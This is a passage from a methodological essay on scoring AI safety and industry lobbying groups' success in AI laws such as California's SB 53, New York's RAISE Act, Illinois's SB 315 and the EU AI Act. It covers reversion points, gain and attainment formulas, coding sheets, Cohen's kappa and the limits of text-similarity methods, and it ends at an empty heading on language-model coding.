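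Agenda-setting power is control over what legislators discuss. Political scientists call it the "second face of power" to distinguish it from power over the decisions themselves. Kimball, Baumgartner and colleagues (2012), in *Who cares about the lobbying agenda?*, argue that inequality between interests shows up at this stage. They compared the 98 lobbying issues with the problems Americans told pollsters were the country's most important, and found little overlap. An organisation's record on the issues that lobbyists pursue gives no information about problems that no lobbyist takes up.

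A demand may be missing from a law because no legislator found it practical or because the group never put it to that legislature, rather than because an opponent defeated it. The Future of Life Institute addressed its pause letter to AI labs, so it would be harsh to count the pause as a loss in California's legislature. A sensible rule is to count a demand against a group only if the group put it to the legislature being scored, and to report separately how many demands legislators rejected and how many they never introduced.

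### Illinois and the record on audits

Adding one law to the count can matter a lot, as a new Illinois law shows. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It is the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

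The table uses illustrative coding to show how often a group that asked for mandatory independent audits everywhere would find them in the American texts. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, serves as the failed bill. It would have required annual third-party audits.

| Texts included | Texts that match the demand for audits |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 0 of 2 |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | 1 of 3 |
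| All three, plus SB 1047 as the legislature passed it | 2 of 4 |
| All three, plus SB 1047 as the veto left it | 1 of 4 |

Illinois's legislature voted for mandatory audits, and California's had done so two years earlier in SB 1047. Looking only at the two laws from California and New York could therefore lead to the false conclusion that legislatures won't accept them. But SB 1047 was vetoed and created no duties, so it can't count as a match when the question is what became law. The table's last two rows address different questions, and averaging them would not give a meaningful result for either.

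Counting states equally may also understate the effect of the Illinois law. It requires audits of frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York use the same revenue figure for large developers, so the three laws probably cover many of the same companies. If OpenAI has to pass an audit in Illinois, requiring the same audit in a second state would add little. A group could therefore get most of the practical benefit it wanted from audits and still score only 1 out of 3.

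The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 may not always deserve a full score. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, so legislators still have time to change the requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the auditors check only whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. That fully matches a demand for independent checks on compliance, but a group that wanted outsiders to judge whether a model is safe to release got something weaker, and a coder might give it 0.5 for Illinois instead of 1.

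### Federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is a different kind of omission. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version of the ban. AI safety groups including Encode and the Future of Life Institute had opposed the idea, so they got what they wanted on this issue.

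No statute records the defeat of the proposed ban on state AI laws, so a coder who scores only new laws will miss it. Yet it may have mattered more to the groups than any clause in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since a ban could have made both laws largely unenforceable. An unweighted list that included the defeat would count it the same as a single reporting deadline, which makes this one of the clearest cases for weighting issues by salience.

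The vote is weak evidence of influence. State officials from both parties had also opposed the ban, and the 99 to 1 margin suggests it would have failed even without the safety groups. The win was also provisional, because President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December. Coders have to set a cut-off date for defensive wins like this, since a later Congress can reverse them.

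Federal inaction can count against the same groups. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that when Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. A group that opposed the ban and also asked Congress for binding national rules would have gotten the first but not the second. Counting only the vote on the ban would make its federal record look perfect.

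### Why study prominent laws anyway

Random samples of lobbying issues are a poor way to study AI safety groups because they would include so few relevant issues. Kimball and colleagues report that science and technology made up only 7% of the American sample of 98 issues, or about seven issues. That sample is more than 20 years old, and AI would take up a larger share today, but a researcher might still have to interview hundreds of lobbyists to find a handful of disputes over frontier models.

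Prominent laws also leave better evidence. Groups publish detailed letters and amendments on bills that might pass, while a coder may find only a group's name on a list of supporters for an obscure bill. The trade-off Dür describes is therefore less severe for SB 53 than for a bill that died in committee, because more organisations will have stated positions on individual clauses.

The laws also matter in themselves. Someone who wants to know how far safety groups got what they asked for in SB 53 doesn't need SB 53 to represent American lobbying in general. Levi and colleagues found that only California, New York and Illinois had a law of this type in July 2026, so a researcher could study all three states' laws instead of generalising from a sample.

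Such a study still couldn't estimate how often safety groups succeed across all their campaigns. To estimate that, a researcher could adapt the American method and ask the lobbyists at each safety group what they worked on most recently, repeating the question every few months. The answers would include bills that died, amendments that nobody reported and attempts to stop pre-emption. Safety groups have so few lobbyists that one researcher could probably interview them all.

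## How a score is calculated

Once a coder knows the issues and each group's position on them, they can calculate each group's score with a formula. Researchers use several formulas, and an industry body can score higher than a safety group on one and lower on another, even with the same positions and the same law.

In a made-up example, legislators are deciding how strict the rules for AI developers should be, on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 100 (the strictest rule anyone has proposed). No law exists yet, and they adopt a rule at 30. Group A, an ambitious safety group, wanted 100. Group B, a more moderate safety group, wanted 40. An industry body wanted 10.

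### The outcome and the reversion point

The outcome is the policy that the decision produces. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) excludes the policy's later effects on society.

The reversion point is the policy that would apply without a new law. To find it, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, asked European Commission officials where policy would have ended up if the EU institutions had failed to agree. In nearly all cases it was the status quo, the policy already in force. The reversion point and the status quo differ when an existing rule is about to expire. Suppose a temporary rule at 60 expires this year and legislators replace it with a permanent one at 30. Group A has lost 30 points relative to the status quo but gained 30 relative to the reversion point, which is 0. The reversion point is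 the better baseline because the rule at 60 was going to expire anyway.

The reversion point can also change between rounds of legislation. If EU legislators had failed to agree on the original chapter on general-purpose models, the EU would have had no rules written for those models. By the time they revised the Act through the Digital Omnibus, the 2024 Act would have stayed in force without a deal. A safety group that won a clause in 2024 and defended it in 2026 therefore gained in the first round but not the second, even if defending the clause took more work.

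### The formulas

In the formulas below, x is a group's ideal point, O is the outcome and R is the reversion point. Vertical bars mean the size of a difference regardless of its sign, so |40 − 30| and |30 − 40| are both 10.

An ordinal score puts results into ranked categories, such as 1 for a demand that the law meets, 0.5 for one that it partly meets and 0 for one that it doesn't meet. A coder can often assign these by comparing a demand with a clause. On a numerical scale, the coder has to choose cut-offs, for example:

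score = 1 if |x − O| is at most 10; 0.5 if it is more than 10 but at most 50; 0 if it is more than 50

Group B is 10 points from the outcome and scores 1, the industry body is 20 points away and scores 0.5, and group A is 70 points away and scores 0. The cut-offs are arbitrary. If the coder moved the second one from 50 to 75, group A would score 0.5, the same as the industry body. But with ordinal scores, the coder doesn't have to decide whether a clause belongs at 30 or 35, which is often impossible to tell from a legal text.

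Plain distance uses the exact positions. Dividing the distance by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a score on which higher is better:

plain attainment = 1 − |x − O| / 100

Group A scores 0.30, group B 0.90 and the industry body 0.80.

Schneider and Baltz measured how much a government's position moved towards a group. As Dür describes their method, they took the distance between the group's ideal point and the lead ministry's initial position, and subtracted the distance between the ideal point and the final national position:

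change in distance = |x − S| − |x − E|

Here S is the starting position and E is the end position. A coder can adapt this to a bill by using the first draft as the start and the adopted law as the end. If the draft in the example was at 50, group A scores 50 − 70 = −20, group B scores 10 − 10 = 0, and the industry body scores 40 − 20 = +20. This is a reasonable way to study changes to a bill after its introduction, but it omits anything groups achieved earlier. Dür notes that decision-makers may take a group's demands into account in their opening position, or may share its views because voters chose them for that reason. In both cases the position has little room to move towards the group, so the formula understates the group's influence.

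Dür and colleagues use the reversion point as the baseline instead:

gain = |x − R| − |x − O|

A group's score is how far it would have been from its ideal point without a law, minus how far it is with one. Group A scores 100 − 70 = +30, group B scores 40 − 10 = +30, and the industry body scores 10 − 20 = −10, which is a loss.

Paired comparisons, a method that Dür takes from Verschuren and Arts (2005), in *Quantifying influence in complex decision making by means of paired comparisons*, rank the groups against one another. For every pair of groups i and j, group i scores:

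1 if |xᵢ − O| < |xⱼ − O|; ½ if the two distances are equal; 0 if |xᵢ − O| > |xⱼ − O|

Each group's total is the sum of its scores against all the others. Group B is closer to the outcome than both other groups, so it gets 2. The industry body is closer than group A, so it gets 1, and group A gets 0.

The postprint of Dür's article has the inequality signs reversed, which gives the point to whichever actor is farther from the outcome. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Dür says the method finds which actor's preference was closer and objects that it puts actors with extreme preferences at a disadvantage. Both statements would be false of the formula as printed, which would put group A first. Dür and colleagues also cite Verschuren and Arts for the idea that closer actors are more successful.

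After the ranking, the researcher credits a group with influence only if its success didn't come from something else, such as an alliance with a more powerful actor. This step requires a judgement about each pair of groups, or n(n − 1)/2 judgements for n groups. Three groups require three judgements, but SB 53's 48 listed supporters and eight business opponents would require 1,540.

The table gives the results for the law at 30 and for a veto, which leaves the outcome at 0. The ordinal scores use the cut-offs of 10 and 50, and the change in distance is measured from an assumed draft at 50.

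| Measure | A, law at 30 | B, law at 30 | Industry, law at 30 | A, veto | B, veto | Industry, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal score | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plain attainment | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Change in distance | −20 | 0 | +20 | −50 | −30 | +30 |
| Gain over the reversion point | +30 | +30 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paired comparisons | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

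### Why industry beats group A on one measure and loses on the other

The law was 20 points from the industry body's ideal and 70 points from group A's, so the industry body scores much higher on plain attainment. But without a law, the industry body would have been only 10 points from its ideal, and group A would have been 100 points from its own. The law therefore left the industry body 10 points further away and brought group A 30 points closer, so the industry body would have preferred no law, while group A is better off with this one.

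These results are consistent because plain attainment measures how far a group got what it asked for, while gain measures how much better the law is for that group than having no law. Gain is usually more informative for comparing groups that want change with groups that don't, because plain attainment credits groups that don't want change with a status quo they already had.

Both measures assume that a group always prefers outcomes closer to its ideal point, and that it dislikes an outcome 10 points too strict as much as one 10 points too lenient. Dür and colleagues state these assumptions, which are common in this kind of research, but they may not hold for AI laws. A safety group might prefer no law to a weak one because it fears that legislators would consider the problem solved after passing the weak one. If group A felt this way about a law at 30, its gain of +30 would have the wrong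 sign.

The second assumption is doubtful for the industry body. It asked for 10, so the formulas treat a law at 0 and a law at 20 as equally bad for it. But its members might prefer no duties at all, and may have asked for 10 only to look reasonable. If their ideal point is 0, their plain attainment falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and their loss grows from 10 points to 30.

### When a bill fails

A veto returns policy to the reversion point. Each group is then as far from the outcome as it is from the reversion point, so every gain is zero. Plain attainment still varies, from 0 for group A to 0.90 for the industry body. The same would be true of SB 1047 if the reversion point is California's law without the bill.

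Bernhagen and colleagues treat failure the same way. Of the 112 EU issues in their data, eight were still undecided. For three of those, the Commission confirmed that it would withdraw the proposal, so Bernhagen and colleagues set the outcome at the reversion point. In their later paper, Dür and colleagues tried assuming that every proposal without a recorded outcome had failed, and their main findings didn't change.

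Scoring everyone zero is accurate because nobody's legal position changed, but it doesn't reflect the fight over the bill. The industry body would score zero even if it had spent months campaigning for the veto. A coder who wants to score the veto itself can apply the change-in-distance formula with the bill on the governor's desk as the starting point. With the bill at 30 and the end point at 0, groups A and B each score −30 and the industry body scores +10. These are the gains from the law with their signs reversed, because the veto prevented the change the law would have made.

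Plain attainment has the opposite problem. It would give group B 0.60 for a veto that left it with nothing, simply because group B asked for a moderate law. Someone who saw only that number might think the legislature had granted more than half of the group's demand.

### What the comparisons on European data found

Bernhagen and colleagues compared several of these measures using simulations and data from INTEREURO, a research project on lobbying in the EU. They found that including a reversion point in a measure changes its assessments of success, but that different ways of including it produce largely similar findings.

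Dür and colleagues compared business with citizen groups using the same project's data, and found the same pattern as in the made-up example. On a scale where higher numbers mean more regulation, the medians were 0 for the reversion point, 27 for the business position, 50 for the outcome and 100 for the citizen group position. A business group at its median position would have a plain attainment of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for a citizen group, so business looks more successful on that measure, even though the citizen group would have gained far more (+50 compared with +4).

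Across all the issues, business groups lost 1.8 points on average and citizen groups gained 25.2. Business groups still did about 20 points worse after the researchers controlled for other factors, such as how far each group was from the Commission's position and how much the groups disagreed with one another. The researchers repeated the analysis with an ordinal version of gain, which counts a gain of more than five points as a win, a drop of more than five points as a loss, and anything else as neither. On that version, 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost, while 39% of business groups won and 44% lost.

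They also tried a ratio that takes account of how close the group ended up to the outcome:

ratio = (gain + 100) / (distance from the outcome + 100)

This measure runs from 0 to 2. In the example, group B scores 130/110, or 1.18, group A 130/170, or 0.76, and the industry body 90/120, or 0.75. Groups A and B no longer tie, and group A's lead over the industry body almost disappears. Even so, citizen groups did better than business on this measure too.

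The agreement between measures is less reassuring for individual groups. Bernhagen and colleagues report that when they calculated one measure of improvement both as a fraction and as a difference, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match apart from scale. Squaring the distances changed the scores much less, with a correlation of 0.97 between the squared and unsquared versions. A comparison of hundreds of business and citizen groups can still be reliable with a correlation of 0.54, because errors in individual scores tend to average out, but a ranking of three or four AI safety groups might not be.

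In the European results, citizen groups gained an average of 30.8 points when the Parliament had full power to legislate alongside the Council, as it did on the AI Act. An AI safety group that gained 30 points on the Act would have done about as well as the average citizen group, provided the coder built the scale the same way.

### Extreme positions

Scoring by plain distance penalises ambitious groups, as the earlier example of a cautious and an ambitious group showed. Paired comparisons can make this bias look worse, because a group at the end of the scale may lose to every other group.

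Gain doesn't penalise a group for wanting more than the law delivered. With a reversion point of 0 and a law at 30, every group that wanted 30 or more gains exactly 30. This makes gain less sensitive to mistakes about a group's true position. In the earlier illustration, the Future of Life Institute's plain attainment was 0.67 or 0.33, depending on whether the coder placed it at outside assessment or at a halt to training. Its gain is one step either way, because the law moved one step from no duties towards both positions. However, gain can't distinguish a group that got nearly everything it wanted from one that got very little, as the tie between groups A and B shows.

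Squaring the distances would break the tie in favour of the more extreme group. Group A would gain 100² − 70² = 5,100 and group B would gain 40² − 10² = 1,500. Squaring implies that each additional point away from the ideal is worse than the last, so the first steps towards an ambitious group's goal are the most valuable. That may be true of a group that fears having no rules at all, but a group that considers half-measures worthless would disagree.

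Gain has a different problem for groups that want little or no change, because a group can't gain more than its distance from the reversion point. Group A could gain up to 100, group B up to 40 and the industry body up to 10. A group whose ideal point is the reversion point can only lose or break even. In the EU data, 228 business actors (36%) were in this position. Dür and colleagues removed all such groups and got the same findings, so these groups alone don't explain why business did badly. But groups that want only a small change can still gain only a little, which probably accounts for part of the gap in average gains.

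A coder could correct for the ceiling by dividing each gain by the largest gain the group could have made:

share of possible gain = gain / |x − R|

Group A then gets 0.30, group B gets 0.75 and the industry body gets −1, meaning it lost as much as it could have won. This score separates groups A and B while still giving everyone zero after a veto. It can't be calculated for a group at the reversion point, because that would require dividing by zero, and it exaggerates small losses for groups close to that point.

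*How To Measure Interest Group Influence*, a study of how Italian professional associations responded to market liberalisation in 2006, argues that researchers can put a number on influence only for groups defending the status quo while a decision is under way. Groups that want change can inflate their demands, but the ideal outcome for defenders is by definition the status quo, so the size of the policy change measures how far they failed. On this view, nobody should calculate influence scores for AI safety groups, which mostly want change.

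The warning about inflated demands is fair, but the argument is too strong. Defenders can bluff too. An industry body may claim to oppose any law when it would accept a modest one, or it may want existing rules repealed. Inflated demands also distort gain much less than plain distance, for the reason given above. And because the argument is about influence, a coder can still report a safety group's preference attainment.

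An extreme group can also change everyone else's score by setting one end of the scale. In the INTEREURO interviews, officials placed the two non-state actors that were furthest apart at 0 and 100 and the others between them. If group A had never lobbied, group B would have been at one end of the scale. With "no law" still at 0 and the other positions scaled up in proportion, group B moves from 40 to 100, the outcome from 30 to 75 and the industry body from 10 to 25. Group B's plain attainment falls from 0.90 to 0.75, its gain rises from 30 to 75, and the industry body's plain attainment falls from 0.80 to 0.50. To avoid this, a coder should define the ends of the scale by specific rules, such as no duties at 0 and a required licence before training at 100, and use the same ends for every law.

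### Issues that do not fit on one line

Every formula so far needs positions on a single line, but some disputes have more than one dimension. One group may want strict audits for a few large developers, while another wants light audits for hundreds of companies. If the scale runs from less to more regulation, a coder could place both groups at 60 even though they want different laws.

Placing even a technical dispute on a line takes some judgement. One of the INTEREURO issues was a limit on the noise of car tyres. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no change (0), and environmental groups wanted a maximum of 71 decibels for every type of tyre (100). The final law set limits between 70 and 74 decibels, depending on the tyre's width. The official whom Dür and colleagues interviewed placed this at 75, three quarters of the way towards the environmental groups' position. The estimate is plausible,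 but it can't be calculated with a formula, because it depends on how many tyres of each width are on the road and how much each decibel matters. With the law at 75, environmental groups gained 75 points and manufacturers lost 75.

The usual remedy is to split the dispute into separate issues, one for the strictness of audits and one for the number of companies covered. This works if a group's view on one doesn't depend on the other. A group that wants strict audits only if small companies are exempt has no single ideal point on strictness, so the coder has to score the combinations that legislators actually considered.

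A coder can also measure distance in two dimensions. Suppose a law gives a group exactly the coverage it wanted but misses on strictness by 60 points. If the coder scores the two issues separately, plain attainment is 1 for coverage and 0.40 for strictness, for an average of 0.70. If the coder takes the straight-line distance across a square with sides of 100, the group is 60 points away out of a possible 141, and attainment is about 0.58. The straight-line measure penalises one large miss more than two smaller ones that add up to the same amount. To use it, the coder must also assume that a point of coverage is worth the same as a point of strictness.

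*Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* (Vannoni, 2016) applies a more systematic version to an EU tobacco directive. It uses multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that places actors with similar positions close together on a map, and extends the gain measure to account for the reversion point. Vannoni notes that the reversion point would have been much closer to the tobacco industry's preferences if he had counted only the dimension for EU intervention. The choice of dimensions can therefore change who seems to be defending or attacking existing policy, and so change the size of everyone's gains. Vannoni offers the case as an illustration and warns against reading much into its result, since it omits factors such as the Council's seven-year block on the directive.

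Scoring each issue separately is probably better for AI laws. A handful of groups with positions on ten clauses provides little data for a scaling program, and readers can check a score for one clause against the text far more easily than a position estimated by the program.

### Averaging across issues

Dür points out that yes-or-no scores can produce a finer measure when a researcher adds them up over many cases. For example, a group that wins on 12 of 20 issues has done better than one that wins on 9.

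Averaging positions on a numerical scale requires a stronger assumption. Thirty points on audits count the same as thirty points on a reporting deadline, but they may not represent equally large changes in the law. Weighting issues by salience doesn't correct a badly drawn scale. Dür and colleagues assume that distances are comparable across issues, as earlier researchers did, and use their ordinal measure partly to check that assumption.

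Gains and losses can also cancel out in an average. A group that gains 40 points on audits and loses 40 on whistleblower protection has an average gain of zero, the same as a group whose bill failed. An average of 30 could mean a gain of 30 on both issues, or 60 on one and nothing on the other. Reporting the number of issues on which a group gained, lost or saw no change takes one more line and distinguishes these cases.

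The choice of formula still matters after averaging. If a coder averages the law at 30 and the veto with equal weight, plain attainment is 0.15 for group A, 0.75 for group B and 0.85 for the industry body. Average gains are +15, +15 and −5. Industry comes first on one measure and last on the other, so readers need to know the formula and the reversion point to tell from an average who did well. A coder should publish each group's position, the reversion point and the outcome for every issue so that readers can calculate scores with a different formula.

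## Turning documents into codes, by hand and by machine

Every formula starts from codes, which are judgements about what a group asked for and what a law requires. Two careful people can disagree about the same letter and clause, which is why the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could defensibly score either 1 or 0.5 on general-purpose AI. Written rules make such disagreements rarer, and a second coder can measure how many remain. Researchers who want to cover hundreds of documents often use software instead, and their results then depend on what the software treats as a position.

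### The coding sheet

A coding sheet gives the written rules a coder uses to turn positions and legal text into scores. The illustrative scores for the EU, California and New York use four codes.

| Code | When to use it | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (attained) | A company that obeys the law must do everything the group asked for | FLI's demand that the AI Act place duties on developers of general-purpose AI |
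| 0.5 (partly attained) | It must do only part of it, or the law covers only some of the companies the group had in mind | FLI's demand that the Act cover general-purpose AI "by default" |
| 0 (not attained) | The law requires none of it | A demand to California's legislature for mandatory outside audits, scored on SB 53 |
| Blank (no stated position) | The group put no demand on this issue to this legislature before the cut-off date | FLI's call for a pause, scored on the AI Act |

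The test in the middle column adapts a rule from *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), which compared proposed and final US environmental regulations by asking whether a regulated party would behave differently under the two versions. This question suits AI laws too, because it focuses the coder on what companies must do rather than on how closely the wording resembles a group's letter. If a group asked legislators to leave something out, such as an exemption, the coder gives a 1 when the final text doesn't contain it.

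For each code, the coder quotes the demand, gives the document and its date, and cites a clause of the law. Quoting the demand keeps the coder from rewording it to fit the law. A score of 0 often has no matching clause, so the coder cites the closest one and notes what is missing. The coder also records which version of the law they used and whether existing law already met the demand, in which case a score of 1 represents no gain.

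Blanks and zeros can look alike in a spreadsheet, but confusing them changes the results. If a group took a position on six of ten issues and got what it wanted on three, it scores 0.5. Counting the four issues on which it took no position as defeats would lower the score to 0.3.

The middle code, 0.5, is the weakest part of the sheet. A law that requires audits every two years instead of every year gets 0.5, and so does a law that requires a single audit of a single model. Counts of 1s, 0.5s and 0s published alongside the average don't distinguish these two laws, so readers also need the quotation and the clause.

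### Double coding and Cohen's kappa

In double coding, two people independently apply the same sheet to the same documents. Blind coding means hiding information that could sway them, such as each other's codes. Fan and Yao did the coding for their study themselves, but they fixed their rules before they started and left their software's classifications off the sheet. A study of lobbying could also hide the groups' names, since a coder who thinks a group is powerful may read a vague clause as a win. But anyone who follows AI policy would recognise many of the demands. Having one person extract the demands before reading the final law would probably help more.

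The percentage of codes on which two people agree can be misleading. If both use one code most of the time, they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Fan and Yao give the counts for a real case, in which they judged whether an agency had changed an obligation only editorially or in substance. These are the 134 obligations for which both coders chose one of those two codes:

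| | Second coder: editorial | Second coder: substantive |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: editorial | 16 | 4 |
| First coder: substantive | 2 | 112 |

The two coders agreed on 128 of the 134 obligations, or 95.5%. The first coder marked 20 as "editorial" and 114 as "substantive", and the second marked 18 and 116. If they had assigned codes at random at those rates, they would have agreed on (20 × 18 + 114 × 116) / 134² of the obligations, or 75.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.955 − 0.757) / (1 − 0.757), or about 0.82, above the minimum of 0.70 that they had set in advance. Someone who marked all 134 as substantive without reading them would have agreed with the first coder 85% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

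Kappa is less stable when there are only a few demands. Suppose two coders sort ten demands into attained and not attained. If they agree that five were attained and four were not, and disagree about one, kappa is 0.8. If they disagree about a second demand, in the opposite direction, kappa falls to about 0.6. A study of one AI law should therefore list the disagreements as well as report kappa. If it also uses the code 0.5, it should use a weighted version of kappa, which treats a disagreement between 0 and 1 as worse than one between 0.5 and 1.

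Coders can disagree about what to score. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) had two people label 200 documents from lobby groups' websites by whether they contained policy positions, and the kappa for their agreement was only 0.4. Double coding should therefore start with the choice of documents, because two coders given the same list of demands may agree on every score even if they would have drawn up different lists.

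Agreement also doesn't show that the coders are right. Fan and Yao acknowledge that they may share blind spots, and two coders who both sympathise with AI safety groups could make the same generous judgements. No second coder has checked the illustrative scores for AI safety groups, so they have no kappa.

### Word frequencies and text similarity

Wordfish, a program that political scientists published in 2008, estimates positions from how often documents use particular words. The next year, Heike Klüver proposed using it to measure the influence of interest groups in the EU. If the program places groups' submissions and official texts on one scale, a researcher can calculate the distance between them without coding any demands by hand. The underlying model is:

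expected count of word j in document i = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼωᵢ)

Here αᵢ adjusts for the length of the document and ψⱼ for how common the word is. The document's position is ωᵢ, and βⱼ shows how strongly the word is associated with one end of the scale. If two documents of equal length have positions of 1 and −1, a word with a β of 0.5 should appear e¹, or about 2.7, times as often in the first as in the second.

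Wordfish therefore treats a position as a pattern of word choice. This works if the documents' wording differs mainly because of political disagreement. A letter from a hospital association and one from a chipmaker may differ mostly because of their subjects, and a law differs from both because lawyers wrote it. The program still produces a scale, and the researcher has to work out what it measures. Wordfish also ignores word order, so it can't identify which demand a "not" applies to.

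Text similarity is another common approach. A program turns each document into a list of numbers, such as how many sentences it devotes to each theme. Cosine similarity then compares the proportions in two lists, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a safety group writes six sentences in favour of audits and two in favour of liability, while a trade association writes three against audits and one against liability. The similarity is (6 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (√40 × √10), which is exactly 1. A law with 30 sentences on audits and ten on liability also has a similarity of 1 with both, whether it imposes these duties or rules them out. The score shows only that the documents discuss the same topics in the same proportions, as opponents in a dispute usually do, and not that they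 take the same position.

More advanced programs represent the meaning of a whole passage as a list of numbers, but they can have the same problem. Suresh and colleagues used this method to compare speeches in the European Parliament with lobby groups' papers. A speech and a paper that both supported tax advantages for a European pension product had a similarity of 0.916. Another pair scored 0.904, even though the speech supported the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement, and the paper urged the Commission not to adopt it.

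Suresh and colleagues added a second model that estimated whether one text contradicted the other, which let them reject the false match on the Privacy Shield. Adding this model hardly affected how well the method predicted which politicians and lobby groups retweeted each other. Even a correct match would show only that a politician and a group had similar views, and the researchers warn against treating it as evidence of influence.

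### Two theses on the AI Act

Two master's theses have applied text analysis to consultation responses on the EU AI Act. Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, found that a relatively small coalition of civil society groups was more successful than expected. Loehr completed the thesis in mid-2022, two years before the Act was adopted, so the finding concerns the proposal stage. It doesn't show how well these groups did on the chapter about general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations.

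Loehr preferred software to interviews because interviewing lobbyists and officials might influence the study's outcome. Using software avoids relying on lobbyists' accounts of their own success, but Loehr's conclusion that algorithms avoid bias is too strong, because a researcher still chooses the documents, prepares the text and decides what the results mean.

Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, used the final Act of 2024. Lake started with 440 position papers from the Commission's 2020 consultation and removed those that were too short or not in English, leaving 326. Keyword rules assigned sentences to themes such as fundamental rights, innovation or certification, and gave explicit demands more weight than descriptions. Lake then added up the weights to profile what each organisation emphasised.

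Lake then used a clustering program to sort organisations with similar profiles into six groups. The largest group emphasised technical governance, such as standards and risk assessment. The others emphasised rights, innovation, industry concerns, medical safety or a mixture of themes. The groups mixed different types of organisation. In the rights group, for example, NGOs wrote 43.5% of the papers, while businesses and academic institutions each wrote about 14.5%.

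Finally, Lake measured the cosine similarity between each cluster's profile and two official texts, the Commission's 2020 White Paper and the final Act. Lake reports that similarity fell least from the White Paper to the Act for the technical governance cluster, more for the rights cluster, and most for the innovation and industry clusters. Lake argues that this is because legislators can turn a demand for oversight or documentation into an enforceable duty more easily than a broad ethical or economic goal.

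Lake declines to call this influence and does not try to identify winners. This is the right decision, because the rules code themes, not positions. One coded sentence, from the biometrics company IDEMIA, says that citizens should be well informed of the benefits of facial recognition. It was coded under biometrics and surveillance because it contains the words "facial recognition", and a warning about the technology could get the same code. Another rule matched the word "competition" in the name of the Catalan Competition Authority and recorded a belief about markets.

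The main finding may also be partly an artefact of the keywords. The theme that grew most between the White Paper and the Act was governance and regulation, and its keywords include "regulation". The AI Act is an EU regulation and contains the phrase "this Regulation" throughout. If the rules matched those references, the theme would have grown even if legislators had not adopted anyone's ideas about governance.

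Two inconsistencies in the thesis are further reasons for caution. The main text says the rules captured about 9% of sentences, whereas the appendix suggests about half. The caption of the cluster chart also describes negative values as closer alignment with the Act, although the text describes them as a loss. Lake's explanation is still plausible, but the thesis isn't strong evidence for it. The explanation suggests that a group that submits draft clauses may match a law better than one with equally strong but vaguer demands.

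### An audit of 12,243 obligations

Fan and Yao came closer to what a coding sheet does, because they compared individual legal obligations instead of whole documents. They studied rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before issuing the final one. Software extracted 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 rulemakings and recorded who must act, how binding each obligation is, what the action is and what it applies to. A language model then matched the obligations with 70,075 comments and judged whether each comment supported the obligation, opposed it, suggested a change or took no clear stance.

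The matching worked fairly well. On 100 pairs of comments and obligations, the model's agreement with each human coder had a kappa of 0.82 on whether the comment addressed the obligation and about 0.70 on the comment's stance. The two humans agreed with each other more closely, with kappas of 1.00 and 0.95. The model was therefore less reliable at identifying stance, which preference attainment depends on, than at identifying the subject of a comment.

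The comparison of proposed and final obligations worked much less well. Fan and Yao first used text similarity with fixed cut-offs. They classed an obligation as unchanged if the similarity was at least 0.95, as edited by the agency if it was 0.85 to 0.95, and as changed in substance if it was 0.55 to 0.85. Kappa for separating editorial from substantive changes was only 0.137 against the human coders' agreed answers. Among the obligations that had drawn at least five commenters, the software labelled 58 as merely edited, but that category contained only 15 after the human check.

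A small change in wording can make a large difference to a duty. If legislators replaced "shall" with "should" in a group's proposed clause on audits, the text would be nearly identical, but companies could ignore the clause. Drafters can also reword a clause for clarity without changing what it requires. Scoring AI laws by how similar their text is to groups' proposed amendments would overstate the groups' success in the first case and understate it in the second.

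Requiring an obligation to stay in the same section to count as having survived had an even broader effect. In Fan and Yao's study, it raised the share of obligations that the software classified as substantively changed from 27.4% to 61.8%. Agencies often renumber sections between the proposal and the final rule. California's legislators also amended their bills repeatedly, so a program that looked for a clause under its old number could wrongly count a clause that had moved as one the group had lost.

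The results are another reason not to treat a match as influence. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations, and most revisions were to obligations nobody had addressed. The agency revised 69.0% of those with at least five commenters and 51.5% of the rest, but within the same rulemaking the difference was too uncertain to establish a link. Obligations with at least one opponent were not clearly more likely to change than those with at least one supporter. However, comments are only one channel of influence, and the study did not cover private meetings or lobbying before the proposal.

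### Language-model coding

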